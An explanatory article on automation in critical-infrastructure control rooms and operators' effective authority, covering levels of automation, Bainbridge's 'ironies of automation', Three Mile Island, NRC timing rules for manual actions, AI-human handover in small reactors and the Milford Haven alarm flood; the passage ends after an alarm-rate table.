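# Automation in Critical Infrastructure Control Rooms and the Operator's Authority to Decide

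## Control rooms, automation and what it means for an operator to decide

A control room is where a small team supervises a large technical system that it mostly cannot see, such as a national power grid, a nuclear station, a refinery or a chemical plant. Measurements arrive on screens, commands go out over communication links, and software automates much of the work between the two. The operator at the desk normally keeps the formal right to overrule that software. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the Milford Haven refinery explosion of 1994, the North American blackout of 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 2025 all raise the question of whether the operator could have used that right in practice. AI systems that advise operators or adjust the equipment themselves raise the same question.

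### A shift at the desk

A transmission system operator (TSO) is an organisation that runs a high-voltage grid, and there is often one per country. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis on control-room work from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes four jobs in the Nordic TSOs' control rooms. Balancing engineers monitor the grid's frequency, which falls when consumption exceeds production, and keep it within limits. Switching engineers open and close connections so that power can flow around a line under maintenance, or so that the grid can recover after a disturbance. Power system analysts recalculate how much power the network can safely carry. An engineer on duty oversees the whole operation. Control-room staff spend much of an ordinary shift checking forecasts, carrying out planned switching, talking to power stations and neighbouring control rooms, and writing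 the log.

In a process plant, the operator watches diagrams of vessels and pipes with live values for temperature, pressure, flow and level. The operator follows trends, answers alarms, changes set points (the values that automatic controllers try to hold) and asks a colleague outside to look at a pump or turn a valve. Start-up and abnormal conditions usually require more manual work than steady running. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

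The operator's desk is connected to several layers of equipment. In a control loop, a sensor measures something such as the level in a tank, a controller compares it with the set point, and a valve opens or closes slightly. This happens repeatedly, whether or not anyone is watching. A protection system trips or shuts down equipment when a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for the operator's approval. On grids, some of these schemes affect much more than a single line. *System Integrity Protection Schemes* (2025) lists automatic responses to overheated lines and unstable voltage or frequency that include disconnecting consumers, cutting generation and reconfiguring the network. An alarm, by contrast, changes nothing until a person responds to it. The newest layer consists of optimisers and AI advice software, which calculate better set points or switching plans. Some of this software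 only makes recommendations, while some writes new set points directly into the control loops.

This arrangement came about as companies moved people away from the equipment. Staff once stood in the substation or beside the vessel, reading gauges and working switches and valves by hand, while a central office coordinated them by telephone. On grids, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems brought the measurements into one room and let operators send commands from there. Energy management systems then added software that estimates the state of the whole network and calculates what would happen if a given line failed. In plants, distributed control systems, which spread from the 1970s, moved the control loops onto networked computers and replaced walls of dials with screens. The change is still under way. Svensson describes Nordic operators who ordered one type of balancing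 reserve mainly by telephone. Software was taking over that task as she wrote, while the electricity market's trading period was shrinking from 60 minutes to 15.

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who reported more active balancing work as the grid became more volatile. They regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills it would demand. Svensson's thesis, which appears to draw on the same questionnaire, gives the detailed answers. All 15 expected highly automated tools to become more common, 12 expected them to make their own tasks more efficient, and nine were optimistic about their introduction. Nine were dissatisfied with their current tools. One respondent complained that the alarm system gave many events the same priority,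 which made it hard for operators to know what to react to. Another wondered whether colleagues would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh". The TSOs do not disclose how many operators they employ, so there is no way to tell how representative these 15 are, and their answers are better read as individual accounts than as a measure of opinion among operators generally.

### Levels of automation

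Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a human sets goals, watches and intervenes while machines carry out the moment-to-moment control. *Human control of AI systems* divides the supervisor's role into five steps: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience. In most control rooms, the engineers who design and configure the system do much of the planning and teaching long before the shift begins. The operator inherits their choices and mainly monitors and intervenes.

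The usual scale for how much the machine does has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level 1 the human works without help. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a set of options, then a shorter list, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own rules require it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

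A single level of automation cannot fully describe a system that gathers data automatically but leaves every choice to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises the design method. For each function, designers first examine the problems a given level of automation is likely to create for operators (mental workload, complacency, reduced awareness of the situation, loss of skill), and then weigh the automation's reliability and the severity of bad outcomes.

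One control-room job is relieving an overloaded power line. Too much current heats the line, and the metal expands and sags. If the overload lasts, the line may touch a tree or its protection may disconnect it. The power it carried then shifts at once onto neighbouring lines, which may also overload. The remedies are to reroute power by switching, to change which power stations produce, or, as a last resort, to cut off some consumers.

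| Function | Operator works it out (level 1 for the decision) | Software proposes, operator approves (level 5) | Automatic scheme (level 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Sensors send the current to a screen and an alarm sounds | Sensors feed the screen and the software | Sensors feed the scheme directly |
| Analyse it | Operator judges how long the line can last and which neighbours have room | Software simulates possible remedies | Scheme compares the current with a preset limit |
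| Select a decision | Operator chooses a remedy | Software proposes one; operator accepts or refuses | A rule that engineers wrote earlier fixes the remedy |
| Carry it out | Operator sends the commands or telephones a power station | Software sends the commands after approval | Scheme cuts generation or load, then reports it |

Machines acquire the information in all three columns, even where the human makes the whole decision. The middle column includes an approval step, where software must wait for a person's consent. Decision support automates slightly less, since the software recommends and the operator enters the commands. In both arrangements, the operator may never see the remedies that the software rejected.

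Researchers dispute how well such schemes predict what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, agreed with another researcher, Kaber, that models of this kind may fail to describe operators' behaviour in complex systems, because factors other than human information processing also shape the result. The levels also do not account for how much time the operator has. An operator with an hour to veto a plan (level 6) may have far more control over it than one with ten seconds to approve it (level 5), even though the scale ranks level 6 as more automated.

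### The ironies of automation

Most later work draws on an argument that Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out in five pages. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system, but designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Operators are also left with the tasks that designers do not know how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about supporting.

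The operator's remaining job is mainly to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced process operators brought a plant to a new output smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Experts who have spent years monitoring may now perform like novices. They will find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. And because they take over only when something is already wrong, they need more skill than routine operation demands.

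The operator's knowledge suffers as well. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which a classroom does not provide. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Even within a single shift, an operator who has only been watching lacks the running picture of the plant's state and his own next moves that he would have if he were controlling it by hand. This is the picture that the early arrivals came in to build, and without it he has little to go on if he has to act fast.

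Monitoring an automated plant is difficult. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. So the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault so well that no trend appears until it is too late to save the process. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible because the company installed the computer to weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the company considered inadequate for the job.

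She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and did not conclude that plants should automate less. She wrote that automatic systems should fail in ways that operators can easily notice. Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Since no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies. The most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may therefore require the greatest investment in training.

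Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, some of which favour automation. Ephrath and Young found that people performed better by hand on a single control loop but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. The Nordic grid operators also do not quite fit the picture of the idle monitor, because wind power has so far given them more to do. Bainbridge's argument applies to the stage they expect next, when balancing will run automatically and their role will be to step in when it fails.

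Later researchers named two of the problems involved. Situation awareness is knowing what the plant or grid is doing, what that means and what will happen next. An operator can have only part of it. He may see the load on a line rising but not realise that the line is about to trip. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote an earlier description of it, the use of automated results "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that people also make the opposite error, overriding correct output because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Experimenters have since measured the effect of AI advice on operators in a simulated chemical plant.

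### Nominal and effective authority

Nominal authority is the formal right, in a rule, job description or interface, to approve, refuse or override a decision. Effective authority is the practical ability to change the outcome. The difference matters for both blame and safety. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a setting in which, by default, nobody takes account of what the human does.

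An operator has effective authority only if he has five things at once: the right to act, information, understanding, time, and a working means of action. In the case of the overloaded line, he has the right to act if he may cut off consumers on his own judgement. If he must first get a manager's permission, the manager holds the authority. He has the information if the overload shows up at his desk and stands out from everything else on the screens. He understands the overload if he knows how serious it is and what each remedy would do to the neighbouring lines.

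An operator may be able to act through something as simple as a circuit breaker that opens on command or a phone call to a power station. The interface matters more when the automation is more complex. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, says an interface should let people observe the automated process selectively, show them the possible steps for intervening, and let them quickly start, finish and sometimes revise an intervention. He distinguishes this from an emergency stop because the automation should be able to resume afterwards. The distinction matters on a power grid, where operators are trying to prevent a total shutdown.

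The literature on "meaningful human control" sets out similar requirements. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, trace the phrase to discussions of autonomous weapons around 2010 and say it later spread to self-driving cars. For industry, they define it as the ability of a whole system, including its people, technology and organisation, to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, within the limits of human ability. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), on military robots, draws on earlier definitions to conclude that people need an effective means of intervening and enough time to understand and decide. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), also about robots, requires control to be "effective rather than nominal" and points out that an emergency button gives little protection to someone who lacks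 information, training, physical access or time. *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, an article from the Norwegian maritime industry group Ocean Autonomy, warns that a final approval button can create only the appearance of control.

The agreement is real but less independent than it looks, because the Ocean Autonomy article, which draws on a chapter of the book *Safety by Design*, quotes both Johnsen and Park. These are also arguments about design, and none measures whether a particular operator had control on a particular day. Meaningful human control describes a whole system, while effective authority, as applied to the cases, concerns one person at one desk at a given moment.

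Sterz and colleagues instead name four conditions: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power roughly covers the right and the means to act, and epistemic access covers information and understanding. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which a dull enough job can destroy, much as Bainbridge argued. Fitting intentions, which require the overseer to want to reduce the risk, have no counterpart among the five conditions. A person who could have acted and chose not to is in a different position from one who never had the chance. An investigation that treats the two alike will recommend the wrong remedy, such as a better display for an operator who understood the existing one but chose not to act.

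Time is the condition that an investigator can most readily put into numbers. The operator can change the outcome only if

*time available > time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act.*

The time available runs from the first sign the operator could have noticed to the last moment when acting would still have helped. The time to act must include the delay before the equipment responds, which may be long if a power station has to change its output.

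Bainbridge argued that the operator's role should depend on how quickly a process can fail. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If it fails within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For failures between these extremes, heavily practised manual responses may give the operator some time. Johnsen and Park note that in a critical situation it can take about ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. That is over eight minutes longer than the 90 seconds between the loss of a storm-damaged line and the resulting blackout of an entire state, a case Afzal et al. (2022) mention in writing about network operators.

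Operators may need far less than ten minutes for a rehearsed response to a familiar alarm, while a puzzling fault can take hours. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends measuring how long people take to assume control under realistic workload, and showing them the remaining response time at the handover. Whether an operator had enough time also depends on the period considered. An operator with no chance to intervene in the last 90 seconds may have had ample time an hour earlier to run the grid with more margin, if something on the screens showed a reason to do so.

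## Three Mile Island and how nuclear plants divide work between operators and automation

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania cut back an emergency cooling system that had started automatically and was working properly. The reactor core overheated, and a fault that could have stayed minor became the worst accident in commercial nuclear power up to that time. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the official inquiry led by John Kemeny, expected the escaped radiation to have a negligible effect on physical health. It estimated the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $2 billion.

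### The first hours of the accident

In a reactor of this type, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. High pressure keeps the reactor's own water liquid. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, regulates that pressure, and a relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure rises too far. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held.

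Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. Automatic equipment shut down the turbine within two seconds. The reactor water heated up, its pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The fuel still gave off about 6% of its earlier heat, so it needed cooling.

The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds. It stuck open, and reactor water drained out through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had shut. The President's Commission found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve.

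Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered two high-pressure injection pumps, which began pouring about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the system. The water level in the pressurizer was already rising. The operators had learned never to let this tank fill completely, or "go solid", because that would make the pressure hard to control and could damage the system. Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the panel, concluded that the pumps were injecting too much water. About four and a half minutes into the accident, he shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

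The pressurizer level was a poor guide to the amount of water. The steam generators had boiled dry, so the reactor water was heating up and expanding. After about five and a half minutes, it began to boil, and the steam pushed liquid water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. The operators saw the level climb further and drained off still more water.

Several other readings indicated a leak. The pressure was falling while the temperature stayed constant. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C). One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another called for closing a backup valve at 130°F. But the pipe had been running at close to 200°F for some time because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the higher reading to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. At 4:11 an alarm indicated water collecting at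 the bottom of the reactor building. After 5:00 the main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators switched the pumps off to protect them, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

Someone finally closed the backup valve at 6:22. Frederick gave two accounts of why. In one, he said that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to do. The operators did not restore high-pressure injection for almost another hour, by which time as much as two-thirds of the core had been above the water.

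### Why the operators made things worse

Frederick had the right to reduce the injection and a working control. He and his colleagues also had time, since roughly two hours passed between his decision and the first clear signs of fuel damage. But they did not correctly understand what was happening in the plant. An operator who has the right and the means to act but lacks that understanding can easily make an accident worse and is unlikely to improve it except by luck.

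The control room did little to help them understand. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and no system suppressed the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The instruments displayed pressure and temperature, but nothing directly indicated that the water was boiling at that combination. George Kunder, the plant's technical superintendent, arrived at 4:45 and had never seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was low.

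The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. The training had neglected serious accidents, and an operator could read the relevant procedures as supporting what the crew did. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, had urged the company to send out clear instructions after noticing that operators in a similar accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. No new instructions followed.

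The earlier accident is the best evidence on whether the crew could realistically have decided otherwise. Another crew had made the same mistake then, so the operators' training and instruments are a more likely explanation than one crew's carelessness.

The commission traced the problem to how the industry thought about accidents. Engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which requires a response so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it. They had paid much less attention to smaller leaks, which develop slowly and may require people to respond. Roger Mattson, a director at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described the prevailing belief that "the operator was a force for good". On that assumption, a safety analysis that left the operator out was cautious, because a person could only improve on the automatic response.

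### Deciding which actions to leave to people

US regulations now require displays and instruments that the crew at Three Mile Island did not have. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the guide that its staff use to review reactor designs, lists a display of the plant's main safety measurements, an indication of relief-valve status, and instruments that show whether the core is being cooled. For the design process, it refers reviewers to NUREG-0711, an NRC document that divides human factors work into 12 elements. These include a review of operating experience, task analysis, staffing, training, and tests of the finished control room.

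One of the 12 elements covers function allocation, in which designers list what the plant must do to stay safe and assign each function to people, automatic equipment or a physical property of the plant. A tank that drains by gravity, for example, needs neither an operator nor a pump. If the accident analysis relies on an operator to perform a safety function, the NRC calls this a credited manual action, and the designers must show that operators can perform it reliably in the time available.

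Engineers calculate the time available from the physics of the accident. They estimate the time required from a written sequence of steps, including communicating with colleagues and walking to equipment outside the control room. They must also leave a margin, and one method the NRC accepts is to make it as long as the operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the margin is under 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely and expect at least two methods of checking the estimate.

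An industry white paper, available with comments from NRC (2008) staff, contains enough figures for an example. Boron dissolved in the reactor water absorbs neutrons and helps keep a shut-down reactor from restarting. Unborated water that enters by mistake dilutes the boron. After the alarm, operators should have at least 15 minutes to stop the dilution before the reactor loses its safety margin against restarting. The white paper allows one minute for each separate manipulation. It counts several controls or readings as one manipulation if they are grouped on the same screen or panel section, and as several if the operator has to move between screens.

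The table applies those rules to a simplified response. The 15 minutes and the one-minute allowance come from the white paper, while the steps and the five-minute diagnosis in the last two rows are assumptions for the example.

| Step | Grouped controls (minutes) | Scattered controls (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Read two alarms and diagnose the problem | 1 | 2 |
| Confirm it from the neutron count and water flow | 1 | 2 |
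| Close a valve and stop a pump to cut off the unborated water | 1 | 2 |
| Open two valves and start a pump to add borated water | 1 | 3 |
| **Time required** | **4** | **9** |
| **Margin out of 15 minutes** | **11** | **6** |
| Time required if diagnosis takes 5 minutes | 8 | 12 |
| Margin if diagnosis takes 5 minutes | 7 | 3 |

Suppose the worst plausible mistake, such as closing the wrong valve, would take four minutes to notice and correct. Both designs pass if operators diagnose the problem almost immediately. If diagnosis takes five minutes, the grouped design still passes because it leaves seven minutes to recover from a mistake, but the scattered design leaves only three and fails. The designers would then have to rearrange the controls, find a simpler response or automate the response.

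The result depends heavily on the diagnosis time, and the NRC staff objected to how the white paper treated it. The paper had argued that two separate alarms and good training would let operators begin the right procedure with minimal delay. The staff replied that treating diagnosis as instantaneous was unrealistic, because an accident combined with a computer failure would set off a cascade of alarms. They also asked repeatedly whether a limit such as 30 minutes ran from the start of the event or from its first indication.

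In the final test before approval, licensed operators respond to the accident in real time on a simulator that reproduces their own plant, because paper estimates are not sufficient. The NRC compares how long each crew takes with the time available. The crews must include the smallest one the plant's rules permit. If the crews cannot perform the action in time, the designers have to change their approach, and the NRC advises them to consider automation.

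Regulators also try to avoid relying on operators in the first minutes of an accident. International guidance requires automatic safety systems to handle foreseen accidents for 30 minutes, partly so that operators do not jump to conclusions. At Three Mile Island, Frederick reduced the injection less than five minutes into the accident. US practice is less uniform. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets criteria for which safety actions operators may perform and which must be automatic, according to its abstract on GlobalSpec. The industry white paper lists several manual actions that US plants were allowed to rely on within 15 minutes, including starting emergency feedwater after certain pipe breaks.

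A timing analysis can only test a response that somebody has thought of. The crew at Three Mile Island faced a combination of events that they had never met in the plant or in simulator training, so no timing analysis would have covered it. Symptom-based procedures partly solve this problem. Operators use them to restore basic functions, such as cooling the core, without first identifying what has broken. A crew following such a procedure could have kept the injection running without knowing that the relief valve was open.

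### Predicting how long operators take

The one-minute allowance is also old. The NRC cautions that researchers validated the time intervals in ANSI/ANS-58.8 on analogue controls, and that they may be inaccurate for digital ones. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, tried to predict the time from the layout of the screen. They recorded students and experienced operators who followed written procedures in a simulated digital control room, finding values on the screens and checking them. Their model estimates the seconds needed for one step as

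*T = K₁(1 + S)/V + a + b log₂(D/50 + 1) + K₂S + αS/V*

*V* is the target's share of the items on the screen, so a crowded screen has a low *V*. *S* is the proportion of item pairs with confusingly similar names, and *D* is the distance in pixels that the cursor travels. The first term represents visual search, the terms with *a* and *b* represent movement, and the term with *K₂* represents telling similar items apart. The last term adds a delay when the target is both hard to spot and easy to confuse with other items. The researchers fitted the five coefficients separately for students and operators and for easy, moderate and hard steps.

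On data outside its training set, the model's predictions for a step were off by 3.17 seconds on average, and their correlation with the measured times was 0.66. The model did worst on steps that involved hesitation, checking or repeated searching. In one case, operators took 25.5 seconds on average and the model predicted 17.5.

The fitted coefficients also call for caution. For an experienced operator on a hard step with average features, the formula predicts about 12 seconds, of which more than 10 come from the movement terms. Moving a mouse 800 pixels does not take that long, so distance is probably a proxy for something else, such as checking. Three of the five coefficients for these steps, including the one for telling items apart, were at the lowest values Xiao and colleagues allowed. The model may still be useful for comparing two screen layouts, but it cannot show how long operators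 spend thinking. The researchers also used only successful attempts, which leaves out the mistakes that a safety margin is supposed to allow for.

Software can also save time by operating the on-screen controls for the operator. In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) mapped the location of every control on a reactor simulator's screens, matched written procedures to that map and had software carry out the steps. They reported large reductions in completion time after trials with six graduate students. In the boron example, this would shorten the last two steps but not the diagnosis, and if the wrong procedure were started, it would take effect sooner.

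### When operators saved the plant

Three Mile Island appears to support taking operators out of the first stages of an accident. Lackman and Söderlund (2013) collected evidence against doing so in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*, a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator. They described two events in which the automation lost the power or equipment it needed and people took over.

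At Vandellós in Spain in 1989, a turbine failure caused an explosion and fire. The fire destroyed electrical cables and melted the pipes that supplied compressed air to most of the valves, while seawater flooded the reactor building. The reactor shut down automatically but still needed cooling. Control room operators concentrated on keeping the last two main circulation fans running, and staff adjusted valves by hand, using the wheel on each one. The temperature came within 5°C of the point at which the plant could have lost all cooling. By the next day, the staff had restored the heat removal system.

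At Forsmark in Sweden in 2006, a short circuit outside the plant sent a surge through its electrical systems. Two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to supply power automatically, and the control room lost many of its readings, including the position of the control rods. After 22 minutes, the operators connected the two generators manually, recovered the readings and confirmed that the rods were in place. Investigators concluded that a meltdown would have been likely if all four power systems had failed and nobody had intervened within eight hours.

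The Forsmark operators were therefore needed during the 30 minutes that automation was supposed to handle alone. Their blank instruments at least made it obvious that they did not know the state of the plant. At Three Mile Island, the valve light had misled Frederick and his colleagues about the valve's position, so they had less reason to check it.

Two cases chosen because operators succeeded cannot show how often operators succeed. Lackman and Söderlund make a similar complaint about accident reports, which record people's failures to prevent accidents but usually miss the times someone prevented one early. They recommend observing ordinary operation to count both. Without such a count, neither Three Mile Island nor Forsmark can show whether operators make plants safer overall.

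The cases show that the power to stop a safety system is different from the power to start one. Lackman and Söderlund report that, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the industry tended to automate more and to reduce operators' means of stopping automatic safety functions. At the Swedish plant they visited, operators could not intervene in most of those functions. This restriction would have prevented Frederick's mistake, but it would not have stopped the operators at Forsmark from connecting the generators or the staff at Vandellós from turning valves by hand, because they were doing what the automation had failed to do.

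But a complete ban on stopping safety systems would cause its own accidents. The industry white paper describes how emergency injection can start by mistake while a reactor is running, fill the pressurizer, force water out through the safety valves and leave one stuck open. Operators may have less than ten minutes to stop the injection. Frederick's fear of a solid system was therefore reasonable. After a steam generator leak, operators also stop the injection eventually, but they first confirm that the reactor water is well below boiling, that the system holds enough of it and that they can still remove heat. Frederick relied mainly on the pressurizer level. Requiring those three checks would have given him grounds to leave the pumps on, and he could still have turned them off when they were doing harm.

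### Handing control between AI and people

AI would add another difficulty if it took over some of the control and an operator had to step in when it could not handle a situation. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, argue that the essential condition for highly automated reactors is an acceptably safe transfer of control between AI and human, in either direction. They do not expect fully autonomous nuclear plants soon, so they focus on plants where the operator and the machine share control or the machine runs the process under supervision.

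They analysed how such a transfer could go wrong. The machine may fail to detect that it cannot handle a situation, or request help too late. The human may miss the request, leave the takeover unfinished or take control without knowing the current state of the plant. The machine may also fail to take over from an incapacitated operator. Their real example, from Arkansas Nuclear One in the United States, involves conventional automation. Staff did not properly complete a switch from automatic to manual control of the control rods, and reactor power rose too far within about 40 seconds, less than the one minute the white paper allows for a single manual action.

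Frederick's decision fits one of these patterns, since he took over from a working machine without understanding the state of the plant. The change of control itself went smoothly, so a clear handover protocol would have helped him only if it had also corrected his understanding of what the water was doing. At Forsmark, by contrast, the electrical failure disabled both the automation and many of the readings that the operators needed to replace it. A machine that loses power may be unable to signal that the operator must take over, so the operator needs an independent way to see that it has failed. Mascherona and colleagues include lost power and faulty signals among their causes, but they have not yet tried their method on a real plant. They suggest automated reactor start-up as the first case.

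The NRC's newest rules, known as Part 53, let designers avoid the problem by building a reactor whose safety does not depend on a human taking over. The rules are an optional route to a licence for new reactors and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. They distinguish "interaction-dependent" plants, where operators may have to act to control an accident, from "self-reliant" ones.

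The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, lists the conditions for the self-reliant class. The plant must meet its safety limits without counting on any human action. It must also rely only on safety features that plausible human error cannot disable, whether the error is failing to do something or doing the wrong thing. Frederick's mistake, reducing emergency cooling at the wrong moment, was of the second kind, so a plant where an operator could repeat it with the same result would not qualify.

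Self-reliant plants still have operators, who work under a general licence instead of the operator and senior operator licences required at interaction-dependent plants. The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires self-reliant plants to have enough operators to monitor the reactors continuously. In both classes, operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from where they are, and the control system must show directly whether important relief valves are open or closed. Interaction-dependent plants must also use human factors analysis to justify the number and qualifications of their operators.

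The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows a plant to adjust its output automatically to demand from the grid, provided that an operator, an automatic control system or a protection system can refuse a demand that would threaten safety. In an emergency, a suitably licensed operator must approve any step that the licence forbids but that is needed immediately to protect the public, when no permitted step would protect people as well.

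That leaves operators at self-reliant plants with considerable formal authority in situations the designers did not foresee. They may also have little experience to guide them, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Part 53 requires training and proficiency programmes, and every plant must make engineering expertise available to the operators on shift when they meet something their procedures and training do not cover. At Three Mile Island, Kunder reached the control room 45 minutes into the accident, and nobody closed the backup valve until more than an hour and a half after that.

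## The 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion and the operator as a counted safety barrier

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, about five hours after an electrical storm had disrupted several of its units. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, the reverse of the error at Three Mile Island. In the last minutes before the explosion, alarms arrived faster than anyone could have handled them. Chemical companies routinely count an operator's response to an alarm as a safety barrier and give it a numerical value, so it matters whether an operator in that position could have responded.

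### Five hours of recovery

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. According to its short official summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lightning started a fire at the unit that distilled crude oil and supplied the neighbouring Pembroke Cracking Company. Over the morning, staff shut down all of the company's units except the fluidised catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

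In that unit, pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stayed shut. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where a refinery burns gas that it has to release. A vessel called the knock-out drum removes liquid from the gas before it reaches the flame, but the flare system was not designed for this much liquid. Liquid passed through the drum into its outlet pipe, which failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached a source of ignition some 110 metres away and exploded. The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to cool the nearby vessels and let the fires burn. The last fire went out two days later.

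HSE blamed a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems. Maintenance of the plant and its instruments was inadequate, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The screens lacked an overview of the process, and there were too many alarms. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

The last criticism is the most important for the operators' authority. Staff had already shut down the other cracking units that morning, so shutting one down was clearly possible, and they had hours to do it. But the operators had poor information. Someone who believed the outlet valve was open had little reason to suspect that the vessel was filling. An overview comparing the liquid entering and leaving each vessel might have exposed the error, because the two figures would have differed for as long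 as the valve was shut.

Whether the operators could have decided otherwise therefore depends on who chose to keep the unit running and what that person believed about the vessel. A better display might have changed the operators' decision if they thought the recovery was working, but it might have made no difference if a manager wanted the unit kept running.

### One alarm every 2.4 seconds

According to HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling*, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. This often-quoted figure works out to one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or one every 4.8 seconds for each operator if they divided the work evenly.

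The usual benchmarks for alarm rates are the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) guide EEMUA 191, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. All three appeared after the accident, and the EEMUA guide is now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). The trade journal *Chemical Engineering* reports that all three give 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage on average over the long term. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study by an industry consortium, cites a stricter EEMUA recommendation of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage effectively, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

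| Situation | Alarms per operator in 10 minutes | Time per alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| EEMUA recommendation for normal operation | fewer than 1 | more than 10 minutes |
| Most an operator can manage as a long-term average | 2 | 5 minutes |
| Start of an alarm flood | more than 10 | less than 1 minute |
| Milford Haven, alarms divided between two operators | 125 | 4.8 seconds |

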